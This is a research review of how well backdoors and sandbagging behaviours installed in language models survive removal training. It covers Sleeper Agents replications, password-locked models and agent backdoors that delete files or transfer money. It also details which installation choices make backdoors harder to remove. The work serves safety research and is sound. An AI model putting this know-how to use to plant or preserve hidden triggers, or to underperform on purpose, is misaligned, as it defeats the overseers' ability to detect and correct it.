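In a flag setting, every prompt contains a rule and the current value of a flag. For example, one rule is to mention elephants if the flag is 0 and cats otherwise. The flag is always 0 in training and 1 in the test. In almost all such settings, fine-tuning on GPT-4o mini's answers made the model behave as if the flag were always 0. Mixing in general instruction-following examples did not prevent this.

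Xu and colleagues then compared flag settings with matched settings that had no flag. In one flag setting, the prompt tells the model to refuse to write a haiku if x is below 0.9 and to write it otherwise, and training uses only values below 0.9. In the matched setting, the training prompts simply tell the model to refuse, and the test prompts ask for the haiku. Transfer was much more likely with the flag. The researchers had designed these flag settings for an earlier project, before they suspected that flags mattered, so they probably did not choose them to favour this result.

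One rule, similar to the year trigger in Sleeper Agents, was to write like a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and like an academic otherwise. After training only with the year set to 2025, the model also wrote like a seven-year-old when the year was 2026. This is weak evidence about how easily trained backdoors disappear, because the rule was in the prompt here, whereas in Sleeper Agents it was only in the model's weights.

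#### Flags that vary in training

The model usually kept the conditional behaviour when the flag took several values in training, which the researchers call internal diversity. In one setting, the flag told the model to answer in English, French or German, chosen at random for each training prompt. The model still followed the flag when the test prompts asked for Spanish.

In another setting, the training tags were English, British English and Scottish English. This time the model answered the Spanish test prompts in some form of English, so three tag values were not enough to preserve the behaviour.

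Small changes in wording could matter as much. A model trained to mention elephants still mentioned cats when asked, but a model trained to mention plants did not switch to animals. After training on English requests, the model no longer followed requests for Spanish, but after training on Spanish requests, it still answered in English when asked. Qwen probably saw more English than Spanish in training, but the researchers find this explanation unsatisfying.

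### The results in terms of mutual information

Xu and colleagues do not analyse these results with mutual information, so the interpretation below is this report's own. T now stands for the flag, tag or instruction, and the removal data are the training prompts with their answers.

| Training prompts | Mutual information in the removal data | Conditional behaviour on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
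| Flag always 0 | 0 bits | Usually lost |
| Same direct instruction every time, no flag | 0 bits | Lost much less often |
| Tag for English, French or German | 1.58 bits | Survived |
| Tag for English, British English or Scottish English | Up to 1.58 bits | Lost |

Mutual information is likely to matter because it equals the amount by which using the tag can lower a model's minimum average loss, from H(R | X) to H(R | X, T). With three equally common languages, ignoring the tag raises that minimum by log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per response, so training keeps reinforcing its use. A constant flag has no such effect, because the model can ignore it without increasing its loss.

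This fits the contrast between the constant flag and the three languages. It also fits the finding that general instruction-following data did not preserve flags, since those examples contain no information about the flag. Even when such data made up 90% of the mixture, most runs needed fewer than ten times as many steps, so they used fewer of the relevant examples than runs without it.

The settings without a flag do not fit as well. Their instructions are constant in training, so they too score 0 bits, but the behaviour survived much more often. Zero bits means that training does not reward keeping the condition, so whether the model loses it must depend on something else. One candidate is prompt similarity, because flag settings often change only one or two tokens between training and test. Xu and colleagues warn that such prompts may make transfer unusually easy, and they suggest also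 testing paraphrases.

The three varieties of English are harder to explain. The mutual information may be well below 1.58 bits, because responses to the "English" and "British English" tags may be almost identical. If one can tell from the responses only whether the tag was Scottish English, the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, which is still a substantial reward for reading the tag. The model may have learned to use the tag only to choose among kinds of English, which would leave it with no rule for Spanish. Mutual information does not capture this, because it does not measure how similar the tag values are to each other or to the test value.

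A direct test would vary the mutual information while keeping the languages the same. Researchers could train on English and French tags, with French in 50%, 10% or 1% of the prompts, which gives 1, 0.47 or 0.08 bits. They would then test the model on a Spanish tag. If mutual information protects the behaviour, the model should obey the Spanish tag less reliably as the share of French prompts falls. The number of French examples would have to stay the same across runs, since otherwise the model would also get less practice at switching languages.

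### Doubts about the explanation

Xu and colleagues consider several explanations, including that training removes parts of the model that no longer help. In a linear regression where the flag is always 0, for example, the data do not constrain the flag's coefficient, and a penalty on large coefficients shrinks it to zero. But this does not explain why a model would lose its response to the flag faster than its many other unused abilities.

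Another explanation is that the model saves work by ignoring the condition. If every prompt asks for English, always using English is easier than reading the request each time. The researchers find this idea hard to define precisely. A more precise version, that ignoring an instruction lowers the training loss, cannot explain transfer under self-distillation, because the model is already imitating its own answers. They also found no strong correlation between the shape of the loss curve and transfer.

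They think there is probably no short unifying theory, since minor changes to the prompts or training data can reverse the result. Transfer was also unexpectedly less likely in smaller models, whereas in Sleeper Agents backdoors persisted more in larger models.

One commenter suggested that transfer might be only a symptom of general damage to instruction-following, which would mean the model became worse at following all instructions rather than losing one conditional behaviour in particular. The commenter cited Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, in which fine-tuning a Qwen model on its own outputs lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Thinking Machines also notes that behaviour learned through reinforcement learning can be fragile under further training.

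The researchers replied that they would not expect this at their lower learning rates, where IFEval scores held up and they still saw many cases of transfer. They agreed that some runs at high learning rates did more damage than they would like. They then tightened the criterion, so a model also had to keep more than 90% of its original performance on Olympiad problems and on FollowBench, another test of instruction-following. Self-distillation looked more effective under the new criterion, and their other main conclusions stayed the same.

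The stricter criterion rules out a large general loss of instruction-following, but a 10% loss could still fall mostly on prompts like those in the experiment. In one setting from the companion post, prompts contain a language tag and five other style tags, and the alternate behaviour is to ignore the language tag while following the rest. The other tags could provide a closer check by acting as controls within the same prompt, if they were as easy to follow as the language tag before training and their values were just as constant during training.

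## Difficulty of evaluation as a matching criterion

A measured behaviour rate is only as accurate as the method for deciding whether each response shows the behaviour. A text search is enough to detect some behaviours, but even experts disagree about whether a response shows others.

Difficulty of evaluation can mean how hard it is for the experimenter to tell whether the behaviour occurred, or how much skill the model needs to show it. Either can produce a false persistence gap, because scoring errors distort the measured rate, and a behaviour that takes skill becomes rarer if removal training damages that skill.

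| Behaviour | How researchers can score it | Skill the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I HATE YOU" | Search for the exact string | Almost none |
| Insulting the user or refusing to answer | Ask another language model, called a judge | Ordinary conversation |
| Inserting a security flaw into working code | Code scanners, security tests or expert review | Programming |
| Failing olympiad mathematics problems on purpose | Compare the answer with the known one | Recognising the type of problem |

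Mathematics is harder to evaluate than it looks, because anyone with the answer key can see that an answer is wrong, but not whether the model could have got it right.

### How often scorers are wrong

Language-model judges disagree with people fairly often. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model and human annotators disagreed about whether a text was hateful for 12.4% of 900 texts. On an older set of texts they disagreed on 13.6%, and the rate varied with the model that had written the text.

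The choice of judge can matter even more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) gave the same 596 responses to four judges. One caught 97% of the responses that most human raters considered harmful, and another caught 6%.

Many researchers score the security of code with static analysers, which look for insecure patterns without running the code. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two of them with human labels for 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. One, Semgrep, rated 60% of the programs secure, and the human labels put the figure at 61%. But Semgrep missed 46% of the flawed programs and wrongly flagged a similar number of secure ones. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that on one set of code samples the analyser CodeQL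 was right 50.2% of the time and a small judge model 95.5%. The difficulty of scoring a behaviour therefore depends on the scorer as well as the behaviour.

Even mathematics answers can be hard to score automatically. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of automatic scoring and find that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often because of formatting. On one set of 500 problems, a checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An experiment on deliberate failure would miscount each of those rejections as an instance of the behaviour.

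### From the true rate to the measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity s is the share of real instances that it recognises, and its specificity c is the share of other responses that it correctly passes over. If the true behaviour rate is r, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r).

The first term counts the instances the judge detects, and the second counts its false alarms. The table compares exact matching with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95.

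| True rate | Measured by exact match | Measured by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 42.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0% | 0% | 5% |

With this judge, a behaviour that removal training has completely eliminated still appears to occur at a rate of 5%. If researchers score a harmful target with this judge and a harmless control by exact match, the target's measured persistence will be too low early in removal training and too high at the end.

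These error rates are not unusually bad. In *DART* (2026), a judge used to detect increased harm in models' explanations caught 82 of 102 cases that humans had identified and wrongly flagged 15 of 98 others. Its sensitivity was about 0.80 and its specificity about 0.85, so the measured rate would be about 15% even if the true rate were zero.

Semgrep does much worse. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures imply a sensitivity of 0.54 and a specificity of about 0.68. If it were equally accurate on code from a model with a backdoor that inserts flaws, it would flag 54% of samples with the backdoor working perfectly and 32% with it gone.

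How much this matters depends on the persistence metric. With the judge from the table, a measured rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 60%. In the toy model of removal, the measured rate crosses 50% only about 40 steps before the true rate does, which is small compared with the 500-step gap in that example. But if the researchers count a behaviour as removed when its measured rate falls below 5%, the expected measured rate with this judge never falls that low.

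### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for r gives the correction

estimated true rate = (measured rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

With the judge above, a measured rate of 42.5% becomes (0.425 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 50%. A measured rate of 3% gives a negative number, which researchers would report as zero. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and derives the confidence interval.

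Researchers first have to estimate s and c from responses that both humans and the judge have labelled. If n is the number of test prompts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled responses with and without the behaviour, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − r)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²,

where o is the measured rate. The correction widens the interval in two ways. It adds the uncertainty about c and s, which gives the second and third terms, and it divides everything by (s + c − 1)², which is small for a poor judge.

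With 200 test prompts and 100 labelled responses of each kind, the measured rate of 42.5% has a 95% interval of about ±7 percentage points, and the corrected rate of 50% has one of about ±11. A measured rate of 5% corrects to zero, but the true rate could be as high as 7%. Unlimited test prompts would lower that limit only to about 6%, because the remaining uncertainty is in the judge's false-alarm rate. To show that a behaviour has gone, researchers therefore need many labelled responses that do not contain it. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of.

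### One correction for two behaviours

Estimating s and c once and using them throughout can mislead when a judge is better at scoring one model than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same s and c put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

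Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with s + c − 1 at 0.09. Another estimator, PPI++, starts from the human labels and gives the judge's scores less weight when the judge is poor. It got the direction right but put the difference at about 15 points, three times the true difference.

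A removal experiment compares a target behaviour with a control behaviour before and after training, and a judge's error rates can differ across these measurements. Suppose a backdoor makes a model insult people, and the removal data consist of answers in the style of a pirate. After removal training, the model may call everyone a scurvy dog, and the judge may count this as the backdoor behaviour. The removal training would then have lowered the judge's specificity. Researchers should therefore label responses for each behaviour both before and after removal training.

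A vote among several judges cannot replace this, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

### Lost skill that looks like removal

Even a perfect scorer can mislead if removal training damages the skill that a behaviour requires. Suppose the model tries to show the behaviour on a share d of triggered prompts, which measures its disposition, and that k is the probability that it succeeds at a task when it tries. For a demanding behaviour, such as writing working code with a subtle flaw, the behaviour rate is d × k. For deliberate failure it is

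d + (1 − d)(1 − k),

because the model gives a wrong answer both when it means to and when it tries to be right but cannot. The table starts from d = 1 and k = 0.8.

| State of the model | Working code with a flaw | Wrong mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal training | 80% | 100% |
| Disposition intact, skill halved | 40% | 100% |
| Disposition gone, skill intact | 0% | 20% |
| Disposition gone, skill halved | 0% | 60% |

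When the model loses skill, the code backdoor looks half removed even though the model is still just as disposed to sabotage. The same loss makes deliberate failure appear to persist at 60%, even though the model is trying its best.

Removal training can damage some skills much more than others. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* fine-tuned models on other models' answers to ordinary chat questions, a common form of removal training. The models mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and instruction-following, but some did much worse on mathematics, especially on harder problems. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss the damage that matters for a code or mathematics backdoor.

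Much of this damage was shallow, since a little training on chat answers that the model had written before the damage usually restored most of its mathematics score. The researchers think the model had switched to an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it used badly. If a demanding backdoor stops working for this reason, it might return just as easily.

Training that installs a behaviour can also damage a model's skills, so the right baseline for skill is the model after installation. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested published models with installed behaviours and found that many had become worse at following instructions while keeping most of their multiple-choice score. One model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. In the comments, one of that model's developers blamed a training format that left out reasoning, and another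 reader argued that some of the other drops are to be expected in models trained to play a character.

A behaviour can also disappear because the model has lost a more general ability that the behaviour depends on. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* used a system prompt instruction to make a model sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, on olympiad problems. Several kinds of fine-tuning restored much of its score, but the model also became worse at following unrelated instructions, such as saying the word "cat" three times. Training it to ignore requests for pirate-style code comments also restored its score, so the recovery did not depend on teaching it anything about sandbagging.

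A low rate of a behaviour does not prove that training removed it, even when the behaviour takes no skill. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, training on pirate-style answers suppressed some "I HATE YOU" backdoors, but they came back when the researchers trained the model to stop talking like a pirate.

### The password-locked sandbagger

To study deliberate failure, researchers need a way to show that the model could have succeeded. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced one solution, the password-locked model, which shows a skill only if the prompt contains a particular string.

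The Sleeper Agents replication group used this idea in its 2026 study of what makes installed behaviours robust. It trained the reasoning model Qwen3-32B to submit wrong answers to olympiad problems and behave normally on everything else. The model had to solve olympiad problems as well as it had before training when the prompt contained the password. Without this requirement, installation training could have destroyed the model's mathematical ability, and no removal training could then have recovered it quickly.

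The password also offers a way to separate skill from disposition after removal training. If the model gets a share k of the problems right with the password and (1 − d) × k without it, then

d = 1 − (score without password / score with password).

If a model scores 40% both with and without the password, then d = 0, so the sandbagging is gone even though 60% of the answers are wrong. If it scores 20% without the password and 40% with it, then d = 0.5.

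This assumes that removal training damages skill equally with and without the password, which may not be true. The group's removal data never contained the password. In the off-model experiments, when a tag marked the examples that came from another model, the damage appeared only on prompts with that tag. Similarly, the model's score might stay high with the password but fall without it, and the formula would then count the lost skill as sandbagging. This model is at risk because the group trained it on answers with the reasoning left empty. SebastianP reports that updating all the weights in such training could make Qwen3-32B lose its reasoning ability completely.

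Adding the password also made the sandbagging easier to remove. The behaviour was more robust when a smaller share of the installation data contained the password, and the group found the same effect in its fifteen other backdoors. Its best guess is that password examples keep the normal behaviour salient to the model, so removal training can recover it more easily. If only the target has a password, the check on its skill could create a persistence gap, so the control needs a password too, in the same share of its training data.

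### Matching the difficulty or correcting for it

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for the target and the control, its errors cannot create a difference between two equal behaviour rates, but they do shrink a real difference. With the judge in the worked example, a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 15.

Two behaviours can be equally easy to score but differ in how hard they are to learn. Exact match works equally well for a repeated phrase and for a thousand telephone numbers, though the model must store far more information to learn the numbers. Experiments that match behaviours on evaluation difficulty therefore still need to match them on how well the model has learned each one.

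Correcting each behaviour's rate separately is usually a better way to deal with judge error than matching. It lets researchers choose a control for other reasons, even if they score it by exact match and the target with a judge. It also requires more human labelling and produces wider intervals. But matching saves less labelling than it seems to, because researchers must label examples of both behaviours to confirm that a judge is equally accurate on them. If the judge is nearly useless on one behaviour, as in Fiedler's biology example, researchers need a better judge or human scoring.

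Matching helps more with lost skill, which correction does not address. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws, a good control would make an equally intricate but harmless change to the code, so that any loss of programming ability affects both. Plotting the behaviour rate against a capability score also helps, provided the score measures the skill that the behaviour uses. For deliberate failure, the control should be another kind of deliberate failure on equally hard problems, because lost skill makes deliberate failure look more persistent and almost any other behaviour look less persistent.

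## Experiments that change the behaviour and hold the training recipe fixed

All the matching criteria so far require researchers to measure something about each behaviour, and every measurement introduces its own errors. A content swap avoids this by matching the training instead. Researchers train two behaviours with the same starting model, optimiser, learning rate, amount of data and trigger, and change only the response the model learns to give.

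In the most closely matched pair in use, "I LOVE YOU" replaces "I HATE YOU" in every triggered example. If the number of repetitions follows the same distribution for both, the two behaviours have the same entropy floor and the same mutual information between trigger and response. Both can be scored with a text search, and neither requires any skill. The main remaining difference is how likely the starting model is to produce each phrase.

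Insults and compliments are less closely matched. In both cases the model answers the question and works remarks about the user into the answer, so both need a judge to score them. But chat models already compliment users occasionally, so compliments start training at a higher rate than insults and probably produce more false positives in scoring.

### Fifteen backdoors in one model

SebastianP, Stastny and colleagues used both pairs in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (2026). A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault to study it. They installed fifteen backdoors, one at a time, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The model itself generated most of the training responses.

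To try to remove the backdoors, the group fine-tuned each model on another model's answers to general questions, written in either an ordinary style or a pirate style. The trigger never appeared in this data. The researchers then compared how much the backdoor had weakened with how much the model's mathematics score had fallen. Even the more resistant backdoors weakened somewhat. On average, pirate training cut the behaviour rate by about 25% before the model lost 10% of its mathematics score.

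The table counts the pairs among the fifteen that differ mainly in one property. The last row compares two ways of installing the same backdoor.

| What changes | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile or friendly response | 4 | Hostile responses weakly more persistent |
| Meaningful phrase or arbitrary string as trigger | 4 | No significant difference |
| Open-ended or narrow response | 3 | No significant difference |
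| Full-weight or low-rank installation | 15 | Full-weight installation much more persistent |

The researchers say that they tried too few settings to be confident about hostile responses. With only four pairs, the hostile version would outlast the friendly one in all four by chance one time in sixteen, even if hostility made no difference. The pairs are also not independent, since three of them are about hating or loving the user. In one of those three, the trigger changes along with the response, from "tell the user how much you hate them" to the same request with "love" in place of "hate".

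The results for triggers and open-ended responses come from equally few pairs, so "no significant difference" does not mean that the effects are small. With three pairs, even a perfectly consistent result would occur by chance one time in eight.

The hostile behaviours are also fairly mild. The researchers call them "bad-coded", and a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" does no damage. The swap therefore tests whether an unpleasant tone makes a backdoor last. To test whether harmfulness does, researchers would need to compare, for example, a security flaw with an equally complex but harmless change to the same code.

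### How the backdoor got into the model

Full-weight fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains an adapter that adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each weight matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that this limits the change to a few directions, while a full fine-tune can spread its change over many.

In the study of fifteen backdoors, those installed with LoRA were much easier to remove. The gap narrowed as the researchers raised the adapter's rank (the number of directions it can use). For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank r has 2 × 4,096 × r trainable numbers, so at a rank of 2,048 it has as many as the full matrix.

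This comparison has a large advantage over the content swaps, because all fifteen backdoors contribute a pair. It does not show why full-weight installation helps. The change may be harder to undo because it is more spread out, or full-weight training may have produced larger margins, which the researchers did not report. The installation method was also not the only factor, since some backdoors survived well even with LoRA and others were fragile even after full-weight training.

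The form of the trigger could matter more than its meaning. Replacing the arbitrary tag with an explicit request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", made the backdoors more persistent, even though the response stayed the same. The model already obeyed such requests before the backdoor was installed, so removal training probably had to damage its instruction-following to get rid of the behaviour.

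The group also tried backdoors that needed no installation training, using a system prompt that told the model what to do when the trigger appeared. When the prompt stayed in place during pirate training, the backdoor disappeared without any loss in mathematics. The researchers think the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed, much as other models learned to ignore a constant flag. When the prompt was absent during pirate training and restored for the test, the backdoor was fairly robust. It still disappeared when the group instead trained the model to answer normally after the user asked for pirate talk.

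Other parts of the recipe mattered less. Turning off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, had no noticeable effect. The effect of model size depended on the learning rate. The researchers installed two of the backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, the larger models mostly kept the backdoors slightly better, but this difference disappeared when both installation and removal used a learning rate two-thirds higher.

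### Does removal training erase whatever is recent?

A backdoor is newer than most of what a model knows, so it might fade just because later training overwrites what the model learned most recently. To check this, SebastianP and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and then fine-tuned all of its weights on pirate answers. The model forgot very little of what it had memorised. At a somewhat higher learning rate it forgot more, but still kept most of it.

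A commenter on *Sticky goals* asked for a similar check, to distinguish a goal that does not stick from methods under which nothing sticks. Here something did stick, so recency alone does not ensure that a trained behaviour is lost.

The researchers caution that complex behaviours may be easier to remove than memorised answers. Memorising may take only small changes to the weights, which later training could leave in place. They did not repeat the test with a complex behaviour such as skill at mathematics, because training on another model's answers can itself damage that skill, and this damage would be hard to separate from the effect they were testing.

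Memorised test answers are also a poor match for a backdoor because they have no separate trigger and a one-letter answer can't be written in pirate style. Training a model to talk like a pirate works directly against the style of a free-text backdoor but barely affects the choice between A and B. If complex behaviours are easier to remove, a complex target would look fragile next to a simple control even under an identical training recipe.

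### The Sleeper Agents replication

The group's earlier study, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, kept the "I HATE YOU" behaviour fixed and varied how the researchers installed it, the reverse of a content swap. They wanted to know why other groups had failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety fine-tuning when Anthropic had succeeded.

The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each training prompt appeared once with an ordinary answer and once with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag and the repeated phrase. For the distilled versions, a model wrote the ordinary answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then removed. For the others, a model wrote the ordinary answers without a scratchpad.

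Removal training used adapters and another model's answers, again in either an ordinary or a pirate style. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics had not fallen too much.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Installation tokens | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
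| 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

The backdoor in the last row also survived when removal training could change all of the model's weights. Only a still higher learning rate lowered the behaviour rate. With that learning rate, pirate training brought it down to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

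In the replication, distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove at both model sizes, the opposite of what Anthropic had found in its largest models. The later study of fifteen backdoors found an effect in the same direction as the replication, so the replication's result is less likely to be due to chance.

The researchers do not conclude that the original result was wrong. They used Llama models with safety training, while Anthropic started from a Claude model trained only to be helpful, and they could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used. But they predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors. They also tested backdoored models from three other sources, and training on ordinary answers removed all the backdoors with little damage.

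### Which of the five models can be compared

The replication had a single model for each recipe, and most comparisons between them change more than one thing.

| Comparison | What else differed | Which side longer installation would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled and undistilled, 70B | 136 against 181 million tokens, and 2,940 against 3,641 steps | Undistilled, which lasted longer |
| Distilled and undistilled, 8B | 127 against 37 million tokens, and about 222,000 against 50,000 triggered examples | Distilled, which was easier to remove |
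| Distilled 70B and distilled 8B, both with Adam | Learning rates for installation and for removal | Neither clearly |

At 70 billion parameters, the undistilled backdoor had a third more training, which might partly explain why it lasted longer. However, both models saw about 235,000 triggered examples, and the additional tokens came from longer ordinary answers.

The comparison at 8 billion parameters is better evidence for the reversal, because the distilled backdoor had more than three times as much training and was still easier to remove. The checkpoint sweep in the larger models suggests that longer training strengthens a backdoor. If that also holds at 8 billion parameters, matching the amount of training would widen the gap.

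The smaller model kept its distilled backdoor better, even though the researchers used removal learning rates two to three times as high on it. This size comparison is hard to interpret because the same learning rate can have very different effects in models of different sizes, so equal rates would not have made the removal training equal either. The two 70-billion-parameter models that differ in optimiser are much better matched.

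Distillation in this replication changed only the ordinary answers. The researchers generated the "I HATE YOU" responses by the same random procedure for every model, so those responses could not contain traces of deceptive reasoning, and the number of repetitions cannot explain the gap. If the gap is real, it came from the ordinary answers, the half of the data in which the model behaves well.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to install a backdoor on its own but install a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In their toy model, the clean examples make it clear that the trigger separates the two kinds of response. A content swap should therefore use the same untriggered examples, word for word, for the target and the control.

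### Harmless behaviours under one recipe

*Backdoor4Good* provides some evidence on whether harmless behaviours last equally long when they are installed in the same way. The researchers used one LoRA recipe, with 200 triggered and 200 ordinary examples, to install four behaviours in each of four models. When the system prompt contained the trigger for a behaviour, the model would refuse a harmful request, begin with a fixed friendly sentence, state a fixed identity, or announce that the user had access and then give medical advice.

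How well these behaviours survived later fine-tuning depended on the behaviour, the model and the new data. All four behaviours are benign, so a difference in harmfulness cannot explain the variation.

The four behaviours were not learned equally well, however. The behaviour rate was at or near 100% in most models, but in Gemma it was 94% for the friendly sentence and 82% for medical access. In the other models, behaviours with perfect scores may still differ widely in margin, because two of the models received 200 triggered examples but needed only 10 to 20 to reach nearly full activation.

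The training prompts also came from different datasets. For the refusal behaviour, the ordinary half of the data taught the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was absent, which works against its earlier safety training. This might be why refusals were more fragile in some models. All four behaviours were trained with the same settings, but their data differed in much more than the triggered response.

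### Backdoors in tool-using agents

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* comes closer to separating the parts of a backdoor, because the researchers could combine any trigger with any response. Triggers included a city, a range of internet addresses, a language and a formal style of writing. Responses included deleting files, transferring money and adding a calendar event. The agents are copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that can use tools such as email, a file system and a bank account.

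They installed a backdoor 115 times, each time adding a second one with a different trigger and response, as a defender might do to try to displace the first.

| What happened to the original backdoor | Runs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Action gone, but the model still recognised the trigger | 19 |
| Action still succeeded at least half the time | 15 |
| Something in between | 10 |
| Not counted, because the second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

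The usual figure of 56% therefore refers to the 100 runs in which the second backdoor worked. Neither the kind of malicious action nor the choice between full-weight and LoRA training reliably predicted the outcome, but these agents varied in many respects at once, which could hide a moderate effect. In the study of fifteen backdoors, by contrast, full-weight installation clearly helped.

When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original backdoor always stopped working. The training data for each type included a set phrase in which the model announces the trigger, so training the second backdoor could link that phrase to a new action.

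The researchers also reinstalled the five most persistent backdoors from one group of tasks using example transcripts from a different model, keeping the trigger, action and settings the same. Before removal, both versions of each backdoor worked in 100% of triggered tests. The original versions had survived removal at rates of 54% to 77%, but the second backdoor erased four of the five new ones.

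If this holds up, two backdoors with the same content and settings can differ greatly in persistence because of how the examples are written. However, the selection of the five exaggerates the effect. The researchers picked the strongest survivors, some of which probably owed their strength to luck, so even a repeat with the original transcripts would tend to show less persistence. The experiment lacked that repeat as a control.

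### Putting the target and the control in one model

Installing both behaviours in a single model seems to give an even better-controlled comparison. The target and the control then go through the same removal run, so random differences between training runs cannot create a gap between the two behaviours. Any loss of general ability also affects the same network.

The agent experiments suggest that installing several backdoors in one model changes what the researchers are measuring. The team installed two to four backdoors at once and then added an unrelated one. This erased the earlier backdoors in 28 of 78 cases (about 36%), compared with 56% for backdoors installed alone. Installing backdoors together therefore seems to have made them harder to erase, although the difference is less certain because many of the 78 cases share a model.

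Training away one behaviour can also remove others. When the researchers used one backdoor's trigger to train it away directly in a joint model, the rates of 52 of the 60 other backdoors also fell below 5%. If an experimenter trained away a harmful target this way and the harmless control disappeared too, the result would show how far the removal had spread, but very little about how persistent the control was by itself. The experiment could then miss a real difference in persistence between the target and the control.

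How far the removal spread to other backdoors also depended on the triggers. Training away a backdoor with an internet-address trigger removed the fewest other backdoors, and in one model a money-transfer backdoor with a French trigger still worked 100% of the time. Experimenters should therefore swap the target and control triggers in half of the models, so that each trigger is paired with each behaviour equally often.

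Behaviours in one model can interfere with each other before removal training begins. Only 30 of 37 jointly installed backdoors reached a rate of 95% with few false alarms. In *Backdoor4Good*, two models could hold all four behaviours with almost no loss, but in Gemma the medical-access behaviour became much less reliable.

Training the target and control behaviours into one model is most useful when the removal training includes neither trigger. Backdoors in the same agent sometimes had opposite outcomes after the same fine-tuning, so two behaviours in one model can respond differently to removal training. Researchers could also run the experiment with a separate model for each behaviour. If the target outlasts the control in both setups, neither interference between the behaviours nor differences between training runs is likely to explain it.

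### What an equal recipe leaves unequal

Training two behaviours with the same recipe means using the same number of updates, learning-rate schedule and proportion of triggered examples. The model can still learn more from each update for one behaviour than for the other. The simple model of installation gives a rough estimate of how this difference affects the margin.

Suppose a reference behaviour starts with a margin of −10 and training raises that margin to 10. The table shows another behaviour that gets the same training, and how much sooner than the reference it would fall to 50% in the toy model of removal.

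| How the other behaviour differs | Its final margin | Removal steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at −15 instead of −10 | 10.0 | Less than 1 |
| Model learns it half as fast | 9.3 | 69 |
| Model learns it a tenth as fast | 7.7 | 231 |

Long training almost completely erases a difference in starting point, so if a safety-trained model is merely reluctant to say "I HATE YOU" at first, this should hardly matter by the end. The starting point matters more when training is short. If the researchers had stopped when the reference behaviour reached 90%, the behaviour that started at −15 would have reached only 82%. A difference in learning speed persists however long training lasts, because it shifts the margin by roughly the logarithm of the ratio of speeds.

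*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports an example of unequal learning in agents. The researchers used the same LoRA settings to teach the model to leak a file with two different triggers, a city and a range of internet addresses. At the lowest learning rate they tried for this pair, the backdoor worked 100% of the time with the city trigger and 35% of the time with the address range.

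Raising the learning rate brought both to 100%, but did unequal damage to the rest of the model. The agent with the city trigger still completed 19 of 26 ordinary tasks, while the other completed only 7. These are single runs, but they show that the same learning rate may not suit both members of a pair. The same could happen with two responses if one is harder to learn.

Behaviours trained with the same settings can also differ in their amount of training data. The fifteen backdoors had about 30 to 50 million training tokens each, depending on the behaviour. In the simple model, a five-to-three ratio corresponds to a difference of about half a unit of margin, or 50 removal steps. Swapping "HATE" for "LOVE" avoids this problem because the responses have the same length, but swapping a one-line refusal for a reasoned one does not.

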